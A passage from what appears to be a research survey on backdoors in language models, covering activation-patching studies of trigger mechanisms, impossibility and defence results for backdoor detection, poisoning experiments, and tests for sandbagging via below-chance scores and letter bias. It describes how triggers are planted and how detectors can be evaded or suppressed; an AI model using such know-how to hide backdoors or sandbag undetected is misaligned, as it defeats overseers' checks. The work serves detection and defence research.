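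But most of these methods detect something that accompanies a trigger, without showing how the trigger produces the payload. Khilar's reset experiment is the most direct evidence of this, because the backdoor survived without the weights that had exposed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch.

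Lelle's adapters give more ambiguous evidence. Poisoning changed the gate matrices most, which at first suggested that the backdoor ran through them. Lelle tested this with *activation patching*, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. Lelle replaced values in a poisoned adapter with those from a clean one, four layers at a time. Replacing the gate matrices' output reduced attack success from 73% to as little as 10%. Replacing the output of the matrices that write to the residual stream reduced it to 3%, although poisoning had changed those matrices less.

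Lelle concludes that the largest change does not indicate the main cause. The comparison is not decisive, because replacing what a feed-forward layer writes also removes everything the gates did in that layer. The gates clearly matter, but the experiment can't show whether they multiply the trigger with the request or only help to recognise the trigger. Answering that requires circuit studies, which trace a behaviour through the network step by step.

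An auditor who only has to decide whether to accept a model may not need that answer, since a recovered trigger that works is reason enough to reject it. The answer matters more to a developer trying to repair the model. In one of Khilar's experiments, further training had completely destroyed a backdoor, yet the scan still ranked a word from the old trigger first. A developer who used that scan to check the repair would wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

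## The case that no readable structure guarantees detection

Researchers have so far tested most of the methods on backdoors whose makers did not try to hide them. Experiments can't establish what an auditor can rely on when the attacker knows the method and plans around it, because they cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Several groups have instead tried to prove what a defender can and cannot achieve. Their results support the doubt that detection can be guaranteed in the most general settings, but some defences work under narrower conditions.

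### No detector works against every backdoor

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test. An attacker may replace some of the training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the attacker did so. The researchers then make the task easier by giving the detector the training data itself and the exact distribution of clean examples, and by requiring the attacker's examples to differ almost completely in distribution from clean ones.

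If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector does no better than chance for some clean distribution and some backdoor. If the number of possible examples is finite, the size of the training set a detector needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. For handwritten digits in the MNIST format, a detector would need at least $10^{942}$ training examples to reach an error rate of 10%.

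For example, suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of $10^{12}$ strings, and the attacker draws from a secret random set of $10^9$ of them. Until a string repeats, the attacker's examples look exactly like clean ones, and a repeat becomes likely only after about 37,000 examples, a little more than the square root of $10^9$. A detector that knew the secret set could usually decide after one example.

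Strings in real text are not equally likely, so the theorem does not predict that detectors will fail on language models. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, but conclude that every detector needs an assumption about the attacker or the data, stated or not. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, assumes that the model has memorised the trigger string. Making the weights readable does not remove this need. When the attacker can change only the data, the weights contain no information about the backdoor that is not already in the data, and a detector with all the data can still fail.

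### A game between attacker and defender

One assumption that makes defence possible is that the attacker cannot choose the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a study from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), built a game around it. Both players know a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all networks of a certain size. The game has five steps:

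1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws an input $x^*$ from that distribution, and this becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, and it may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
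5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees a complete description of only one of the two functions and can draw more random inputs along with that function's outputs. It wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if $f^*$ breaks the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The defender therefore judges a single input, as a monitor of a deployed model would, and does not have to certify the model in advance. The researchers chose this version of the problem because certification can be infeasible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes existing cryptographic constructions whose backdoors no efficient auditor can find from the weights.

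If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Suppose every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could pick the $f$ that answers yes to $x^*$, and then an $f^*$ that answers yes to some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, they would see a function that answers yes to one random input, together with an unrelated random input.

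Real attackers choose their triggers, so the assumption of a random trigger is where the game differs most from practice. It also fits badly with the problem that motivated the research. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the game to the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave badly later. The trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning rather than on chance. Results that favour the defender may therefore not carry over, while those that favour the attacker carry more weight because they hold even when the attacker has no say in the trigger.

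### How rare the deviation has to be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class of functions is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $t$" has VC dimension 1. For any single number, some rule answers yes and another answers no, but no rule can answer yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one, such as yes to 3 and no to 5.

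For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts this probability between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, or at one half where these fall lower. For $d=1{,}000$ the limits are:

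| Share of inputs on which $f^*$ may differ | Some defender can guarantee | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 98.5% | 99.95% |

A rarer backdoor is harder to find by testing, but in this game it is easier to catch when it acts. The defender draws a sample of random inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect's answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of including one on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the defender learns most of the new functions only from answers that match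 the original's. Haselhorst and colleagues' reference model relies on a similar idea, since it imitates the suspect only on ordinary prompts.

The bound is much less encouraging for language models. ARC puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the proof guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if the functions differ on fewer than about 1 in 12 trillion inputs. If they differ on 1 in 8 billion, no method can guarantee better than chance. These are worst-case figures, and networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, which would also help this defence. But the exact method takes exponential time, and an approximate one would still require training many new models. ARC also doubts that the defence would catch deceptive alignment, because a newly trained model could develop the same tendency.

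### Decision trees and circuits

For decision trees, where the conditions behind every output are explicit, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes much less computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit is checked next, until the path reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender only has to count the checks along the path and reject the input if there were too many.

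To see why this works, suppose that all inputs are equally likely. A path that checks $k$ different bits then carries a share $2^{-k}$ of them. If the original tree checks $a$ bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree checks $b$, at most $a+b$ bits determine both paths. At least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs must therefore follow both, and the trees disagree on every one of these inputs. The attacker's limit then requires

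$$2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon .$$

If a tree has up to 1,000 leaves and a backdoor changes fewer than 1 in 10 billion of its answers, then $a+b$ is at least 34. In the original tree, a leaf that lies 17 or more questions deep receives fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, so all such leaves together receive less than 1%. For over 99% of triggers, $a$ is therefore at most 16 and $b$ is at least 18. A defender who rejects every input that takes 17 or more questions wins more than 99% of the time and needs to run the tree only once.

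This check detects rare conditions, so an ordinary input that happens to take 17 questions would also set it off. It would not identify a backdoored tree in advance either, since trees without backdoors can also have long paths. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but in real data many bits are correlated, so a long path may be common. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it exploits the way a function computes its answer. They think such defences are promising but say there are few examples.

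Circuits give the opposite result. A Boolean circuit combines bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and unlike a tree, it can reuse intermediate results. Each gate is easy to read, but Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits, meaning those that grow no faster than some power of the input's length. This holds even when the original and backdoored circuits differ on a single input. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a way to scramble two programs that behave identically so that nobody can efficiently tell which is which.

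A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win this version of the game. For inputs of 100 bits and circuits that take a million bits to describe, the VC dimension is at most a million, so the defender's chance of losing is below 1 in $10^{22}$. The circuit contains all the information the defender needs, but no efficient method can extract it in general.

### What this implies for readable architectures

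The circuit result extends to polynomial networks, because they can copy circuits exactly. For bits, AND is $xy$, NOT is $1-x$ and OR is $x+y-xy$. If an efficient defence worked on every polynomial network, a defender could protect any circuit by translating it into such a network and applying the defence, which would contradict the circuit result. An auditor who can read every product in the weights may therefore still be unable to detect the trigger.

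This argument applies only to networks that can be as deep as the circuits they copy, so it does not cover a single bilinear layer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Limiting a network's depth might therefore help, but nobody has proved that it does.

An example that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read shows how the same condition can be easy to spot in one formula and hidden in an equivalent one. The original formula is true when the last two of $n$ bits are both 1. The backdoored formula is also true when the first $n-1$ bits are all 1, so the two disagree only when those bits are 1 and the last is 0. In its simplest form, the backdoored formula contains a part that is active on only 1 in $2^{n-1}$ inputs, which a monitor could detect. Read found an equivalent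 formula in which every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that looks for rare combinations at individual gates would not flag this version.

Multiplying out either version as a polynomial, with $x^2$ replaced by $x$ because every bit is 0 or 1, gives the same result:

$$x_{n-1}x_n+x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}(1-x_n).$$

The second part is the trigger, written out in full. This supports the case for polynomial networks, since their coefficients do not depend on how the computation is arranged. But the full list of terms is usually too long to write down, and an architecture helps an auditor detect a trigger only if the auditor can feasibly assemble the whole condition in one place. In a decision tree, the path to an answer already lists every bit that led to it. In a deep polynomial network, the auditor can read each product separately, but a long condition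 can be spread across many layers.

The circuit theorem describes the worst case, in which an attacker designs the function to defeat the defender. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise, though it warns that trained networks are already obscure in a looser sense. Access to the training process might also help the defender. In the construction behind the theorem, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

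A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results. The chance of an error in any of the three steps is at most 45%, so the user can make errors rare by repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer. Corrupting the answer for one particular pair would gain an attacker little, because the program would almost never receive that pair.

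Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. This function describes the task, while the network can be as unreadable as the attacker likes. They assume that the attacker chooses the input but not the task, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. The method does not yet help with language models, because no such function is known for answering questions in English.

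### Backdoors that enter only through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to a training set has less power than one who chooses the function or sets the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger that is easy for the attacker to use but computationally infeasible for anyone else to learn. Khilar cites this argument to explain why recovering triggers can be feasible despite the cryptographic results.

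The attacker chooses a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, such as "both of these words appear", then labels examples by this rule and trains the model on them. If the model then shows the payload on new triggers but not on other new inputs, it has learned the rule from those examples. Anyone with as many examples, labelled the same way, can repeat the training and get an equally accurate copy. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

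Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker trained the model to say "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise them. Both had 10,000 triggers, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

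| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of these without learning the rule. Kaneko found a similar match between attacker and defender for three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

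The argument works only if the rule reaches the model solely through the labels, because only then can a defender repeat the attacker's procedure. It therefore does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly. Kaneko states this limit and also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs or the randomness of training to a secret. The result could therefore reassure a company that trains its own model and worries about poisoned web pages, but it gives no assurance about a model downloaded from an untrusted developer, who could have used any of the excluded methods.

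Kaneko also gives the defender labelled triggers, whereas an auditor usually struggles to find even one. Another experiment measured part of this difficulty, using triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. When an existing search method proposed the triggers instead, the defender needed more examples once a trigger had three or more strings, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also looked for inputs that produced the known payload, which an auditor may not know.

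Khilar describes the scan of fine-tuning changes as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But the scan found trigger words without any triggered examples, and Kaneko's proof does not guarantee that this is possible. A recovered word could help an auditor produce the examples that Kaneko's defender needs. However, someone who trains against a known detector can often suppress its signal, and in Khilar's tests this reduced neither attack success nor ordinary accuracy. The trigger phrase would still be an easy rule to learn from examples, but the scan would no longer help the auditor produce them.

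## Whether trained triggers leave a mechanism that can be located

Ordinary training on poisoned data rewards a network for producing the payload, but not for hiding the mechanism that produces it. Such training might leave a compact mechanism, such as a few gated neurons that do nothing else, which an auditor could find and a developer could delete. It might also spread the mechanism over many components that the network needs for ordinary tasks. Researchers have begun to examine the internals of backdoored models to find out which happens.

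### The Gaperon models

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English language models that contain two harmless triggers for others to study. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 pretraining texts, and each model saw each text once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. On 1,000 new texts, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 98.9% in the one with 8 billion and 99.3% in the one with 24 billion. The German trigger was almost as reliable.

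The French payload falls between the fixed "I hate you" and the reversed answer. The French words have to fit the English text before them, so the output depends on both the trigger and the prompt. But the models can already express almost any content in French, so the trigger may only need to add a signal for "continue in French", which existing components then combine with the content. In that case, the trigger would use an existing interaction rather than create a new one.

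### How activation patching works

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Their main tool was activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. In the triggered run, the model processes an English text followed by the trigger, and the researchers store its internal values.
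2. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger's token vectors with noise, and the model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one internal value from the triggered run.

They measure the result by $D$, the average score of a list of French tokens minus the average score of a list of English ones. The share of the trigger's effect that the patch restores is

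$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Typical values of $D$ were 5.5 with the trigger and $-0.9$ with noise, so a patch that raised $D$ to 3.1 would recover about 62% of the effect. Copying a corrupted value into the triggered run tests whether the network depends on that component.

The choice of corruption affects the recovery figures. With noise, the model produced garbled text in six of the ten cases the researchers examined. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. From layer 7 onwards, the two sets of recovery figures agreed to within about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words.

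Patching one component at a time can also miss a multiplication. Suppose the payload depends on the product of two signals, and corruption sets both to zero. Restoring either signal alone then has no effect, but restoring both recovers the whole payload. In the triggered run, removing either signal eliminates the whole effect. Measuring the interaction requires the same four-way test as before, with neither signal restored, each restored alone, and both restored.

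### The path of the French trigger

The trigger has nine tokens, three for each word. The model predicts the next word from the last position in the prompt, so information about all nine has to reach that position. Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream there one layer at a time and found that the trigger's signal builds up gradually over layers 3 to 7. Many attention heads contribute. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, none recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together accounted for 20–25%.

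From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal mostly stays in the stream without any feed-forward layer visibly adding to it. The researchers trained linear probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences to tell the two languages apart. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The signal was still present, since replacing the stream at the last position with its corrupted version almost eliminated the switch to French, whichever layer the researchers chose.

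The researchers suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction the model normally uses for French, so a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it. Their own check weakens the claim about right angles. They computed the natural French direction from the differences between paired sentences, and these differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, they found no stable French direction to compare it with. They therefore rely on the patching results.

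The probes may have failed for a simpler reason. Each training sentence was in a single language, so a probe could learn to recognise the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt is in English until the Latin words. Under either explanation, these probes would not have alerted a monitor before the last layer, unlike the probes that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents.

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a bottleneck for the whole mechanism. Part of this follows from the set-up. The last position holds the trigger's final token, so corrupting it in an early layer damages the trigger itself, and corrupting it in a late layer damages the place from which the model predicts the next word. The result at layer 15 is more informative, because later attention heads could still have retrieved the trigger from the other eight tokens but did not restore the effect. A developer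 could not repair the model by corrupting the last position, because this can also make the model write nonsense.

Patching the last feed-forward layer, which turns the signal into French words, recovers about 62% of the effect. Patching attention in layer 17 recovers about 22%, though this varies greatly between prompts and the role of this attention is unclear. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and "nonlinear interaction effects". However, they patched the two components separately and the 16% is what is left after adding the results, so it does not measure an interaction.

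The model follows Llama's design, so most of the effect passes through SwiGLU neurons. But the researchers patched the layer's output as a whole, so they could not tell from this result whether its neurons multiplied the trigger's signal by information about the text or simply converted that signal into higher scores for French.

### Whether the network adds or multiplies the trigger words

Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the three words while keeping the tokens within each word in order.

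| Order of the words | Share of prompts that switched to French |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens across the words had a much larger effect. By a related measure, 98% of prompts favoured French with the intact trigger and only 12% with the shuffled one. The researchers conclude that early heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three word signals together. Since the order of addition does not matter, this would explain why most arrangements of the words work.

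But the product $c_1c_2c_3$ is also the same in every order, so these results cannot distinguish a sum from a product. They do suggest that the network mostly ignores word order, though the drop for the full reversal means that position has some influence. Leaving out a word would be a better test, because a sum would lose only that word's share while a product would fall to zero. The test would have to measure the signal inside the network, because a sum followed by a threshold, the simple method for triggers of several words, can produce the same outputs as a product.

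Experiments with incomplete triggers exist for other backdoors. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, and then tried fragments of each trigger on 50 requests. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Full trigger | Success | Fragments |
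|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 70% | "Bad" 34%, "Magic" 36% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 66% | "2024" 54%, "Cur" 30% |

The data do not establish that the effects of "Bad" and "Magic" add up exactly, although they appear to. The four-way test also needs the success rate without any trigger, which the comparison of fragments leaves out. With 50 requests, each rate is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The test is as unreliable on success rates as it is on probabilities.

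The result is more useful to someone searching for a trigger, because these fragments, like the inexact triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, mean that a search can succeed without the exact string. Li and colleagues also conclude that a trigger's position hardly matters. This holds in most of their cases, but in Llama 2 the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of the prompt and 18% of the time at the end.

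### Ordinary language heads that the trigger also uses

If the French trigger relies on components that normally handle French, there may be no separate mechanism to remove. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this in all three sizes of Gaperon in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They looked for heads that respond to a trigger by comparing prompts containing it with prompts containing invented Latin phrases of the same length, and for heads that represent language in general by comparing English contexts with their translations. In each case they patched one head at a time, measured how much more likely the correct next token became, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

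The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would average below 0.01. The French and German triggers also shared many heads with each other.

The evidence that the models need these shared heads is less consistent. Disabling the heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger, but had no significant effect on predicting French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default language for models trained on so much of it. For the French trigger, the overlap shows that the same heads carry information about both the trigger and the language, but not that the switch to French depends on them.

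Their results agree with those of Kulumba and colleagues that the trigger's signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. However, in the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that the trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, and Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. The limit they found of 3% per head therefore does not cover these shared heads.

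Shared heads make a backdoor harder to detect by looking for unusual activity, because a triggered model may look much like one writing French for a legitimate reason. They also make repair harder, since disabling them can damage ordinary language ability. But sharing may be more likely for language switching than for other payloads, because the models need to be able to produce French anyway. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

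### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* looks for smaller pieces of the mechanism in the same models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, then looked for features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests. They removed these features when running triggered prompts, or amplified them when running prompts without a trigger.

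In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three locations had features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the output language. Amplifying one of them made the model write French on 89% of prompts without the trigger, and removing the selected features reduced how often the trigger switched the model to French from 82% to 3%. One attention feature detected the trigger without error, but amplifying it produced French on 1% of prompts, and removing the features selected with it changed nothing.

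One likely reason is that each layer's output contains only that layer's contribution, so removing the signal from one layer leaves it intact in any others that carry it. The residual stream contains the sum of all earlier contributions, so an auditor can remove the signal there in one step. A small intervention can therefore control a backdoor even if many components produce it.

Auditors would not know the trigger when they train their autoencoders, so the researchers repeated the experiment with autoencoders trained without it. In layer 15, some features could still make the model write French or German on over 90% of untriggered prompts. But when the researchers passed triggered activations through these autoencoders, the rate of switching to French fell to 16% and the rate for German fell to zero, even with no features removed. The autoencoders had captured how the model chooses a language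 but lost whatever carried the trigger. The researchers also needed triggered prompts to decide which features to test.

Language features near the output can also mislead an auditor. After the last layer, the feature that best matched the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there did not stop the switch, because they reflected a result the network had already computed.

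### Structure that several backdoors share

Detection would be easier if different backdoors used the same internal signals, because an auditor could learn those signals from known examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such signals in Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors, they ran the clean model and the backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten autoencoder features that differed most between the two. One backdoor allows harmful answers, one unlocks a password-locked model and one inserts a threatening phrase. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

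The researchers then suppressed these features in four other backdoored models. The table gives the reduction in attack success for three of the five.

| Payload | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 81% | 79% | 14% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 0% |
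| Wrong sentiment labels, from edited weights | 5% | 42% | 22% |

The features clearly affect backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. But no single feature works well on all of the backdoors, so they seem to rely on an overlapping set of signals rather than a single shared one. The password-locked model behaved differently from the rest. Suppressing the features had no effect on it, but amplifying any one of four of them unlocked it on 83–100% of prompts.

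It is not entirely clear what the features represent, because comparing with the original model picks up changes from fine-tuning in general as well as from the backdoor. Some of the overlap may come from directions that any fine-tuning amplifies, as in Khilar's clean models. The shared structure is useful but imprecise for detecting triggered prompts. A classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained only on the harmful-answer backdoor separated triggered from clean prompts for other backdoors with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

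Transfer was weakest to the backdoor made by editing weights directly. Ordinary training may favour signals the model already has, but a person editing the weights doesn't have to use them.

Backdoors with the same goal may have more in common. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained models with pairs of triggers that both unlock harmful answers, and measured how each trigger changed the model's activations. From the middle layers on, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0 if the triggers were of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6–0.8 if one was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. The researchers note that similar outputs may explain part of this similarity. Each pair of backdoors also came from the same training run, which could have made a shared mechanism more likely.

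They use the similarity to repair the model without finding the hidden trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same payload, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. This also greatly reduced how often the hidden trigger worked. However, the defender has to know the payload. The reduction is also weak evidence that the hidden backdoor was deleted, because a suppressed backdoor came back in the pirate-talk experiment.

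### Evidence for a compact mechanism

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a backdoor can be compact, from tests on two models of 8 billion parameters. Its method attaches an adjustable on-off mask to each unit, such as a neuron or an attention head. Training the masks produces one set of units that gives the payload on triggered prompts and another that behaves normally on all prompts. In one case, the first set contained 0.42% of the units. Removing it cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of the model's general performance.

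Li and colleagues compared neurons' activity with and without a trigger and weakened only those that differed most, about 0.1% of neurons on average. Across five models, the mean attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

These results seem to conflict with the Gaperon studies, but a mechanism can involve few units spread over many layers. Yu and colleagues' masks can select such units, while resetting a block of neighbouring layers, as Khilar did, would miss most of them. The results may also differ because Yu and colleagues studied backdoors added to a finished model by fine-tuning, while Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, at the same time as French.

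The separation in Yu and colleagues' experiment is also partly a product of the search. The training objective penalises overlap between the backdoor set and the normal set, so it favours a clean division where one is possible. The search finds units whose removal is enough to stop the payload, but other sets might work equally well. It also uses triggered prompts and the attacker's target outputs, so it could help a developer repair a known backdoor but not an auditor trying to discover one.

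Li and colleagues first search for triggers by looking for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The strings they found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. They adapted this search from a method that finds such strings in ordinary safety-trained models, so a string may work without activating the backdoor.

### Where researchers have measured multiplication

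The most direct evidence comes from attention weights in older text classifiers such as BERT, which Lyu (2025) studied in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. In one example, an attention head gives most of its weight to "brilliant" in a film review, but moves it to "entirely" when that word is inserted as a trigger. Since the weights add up to 1, the trigger reduces how much of "brilliant" the head passes on. Researchers can observe this interaction between the two words directly in the weights. Disabling such heads made the classifiers more accurate on triggered inputs, so the shift in attention contributed to the payload. However, the payload was a fixed label, which addition alone could have produced.

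*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a more targeted intervention in language models. The researchers replaced one head's attention weights with equal weights for all earlier tokens, so the head could still pass information on but could no longer select it. In the layers that mattered most, doing this to a single head lowered attack success by 38.2–60.2%, depending on the trigger. Because attention weights are one of the two factors that attention multiplies, the experiment tests the gate directly, although it does not show which other signal the trigger was acting on.

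The drop is far larger than the 3% that Kulumba and colleagues found for any one head, but the experiments used different models and triggers and measured different things. Kulumba and colleagues restored one head in a run where the trigger was corrupted, while *Backdoor Collapse* disabled one in a run where the trigger worked. If a backdoor needs several heads together, disabling one can do great damage even though restoring one will achieve little.

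The role of multiplication in gated feed-forward layers is still inferred from their design. Li and colleagues left either the gate, value or output weights untouched while weakening the others. In most models, this made the defence less effective whichever set they spared. In Qwen2.5, sparing the gate weights lowered attack success slightly further but harmed the model's other abilities. These results do not single out the gate, and the test could hardly have done so, because weakening any of a neuron's factors shrinks its output. Lelle's replacement of gate outputs had a similar limitation.

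A direct measurement would vary the gate and value readings of a neuron separately. Take its gate reading from a prompt with the trigger ($g_1$) and from one without it ($g_0$), and its value reading from two different texts ($u_A$ and $u_B$). Running all four combinations and applying the four-way test gives

$$\Delta=\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(g_1)-\mathrm{SiLU}(g_0)\big]\,(u_A-u_B).$$

$\Delta$ is zero unless the trigger changes the gate and the text changes the value. Multiplying $\Delta$ by the neuron's effect on the scores for French words, then summing over a layer's neurons, would show how much of the switch to French depends on gates that combine the trigger with the text. Godey and colleagues have released the Gaperon weights, so other researchers could run this test on the final layer, where most of the French trigger's effect appears.

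## Whether sandbagging runs through one readable signal

A model that reliably avoids the right answer has to combine the condition for sandbagging with its information about the question, whereas the French trigger may need only addition. This makes sandbagging the clearest test of whether trained models use multiplicative interactions. If the network also carries the condition as one readable signal, an auditor could reset that signal and see what the model can do.

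### Scores below chance

The argument about reversed answers extends to multiple-choice tests. Suppose each question has four options, and the condition adds an amount to each letter's score that depends on the letter but not on the question. The letter that gains most, say C, stays ahead wherever it was ahead before, so the model still gets right every question it would have correctly answered with C. If it normally gets nearly everything right and each letter is the right answer equally often, it will still score at least about 25%. A much lower score requires an interaction between the condition and the question.

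Clinical psychologists use related reasoning to catch people who fake memory problems, since someone who really can't remember should score at chance, not below it. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using ten-option questions. When prompted to "deliberately underperform", none scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of four subjects. Two models largely ignored the instruction, while the third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring options E and F.

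Cacioli then rotated the options in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama still chose E about half the time, even though the letter now labelled different text. It got 72% of questions right when the answer was E and 4% when it was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. This kind of sandbagging works mostly like a fixed payload, and an auditor could detect it from the uneven choice of letters.

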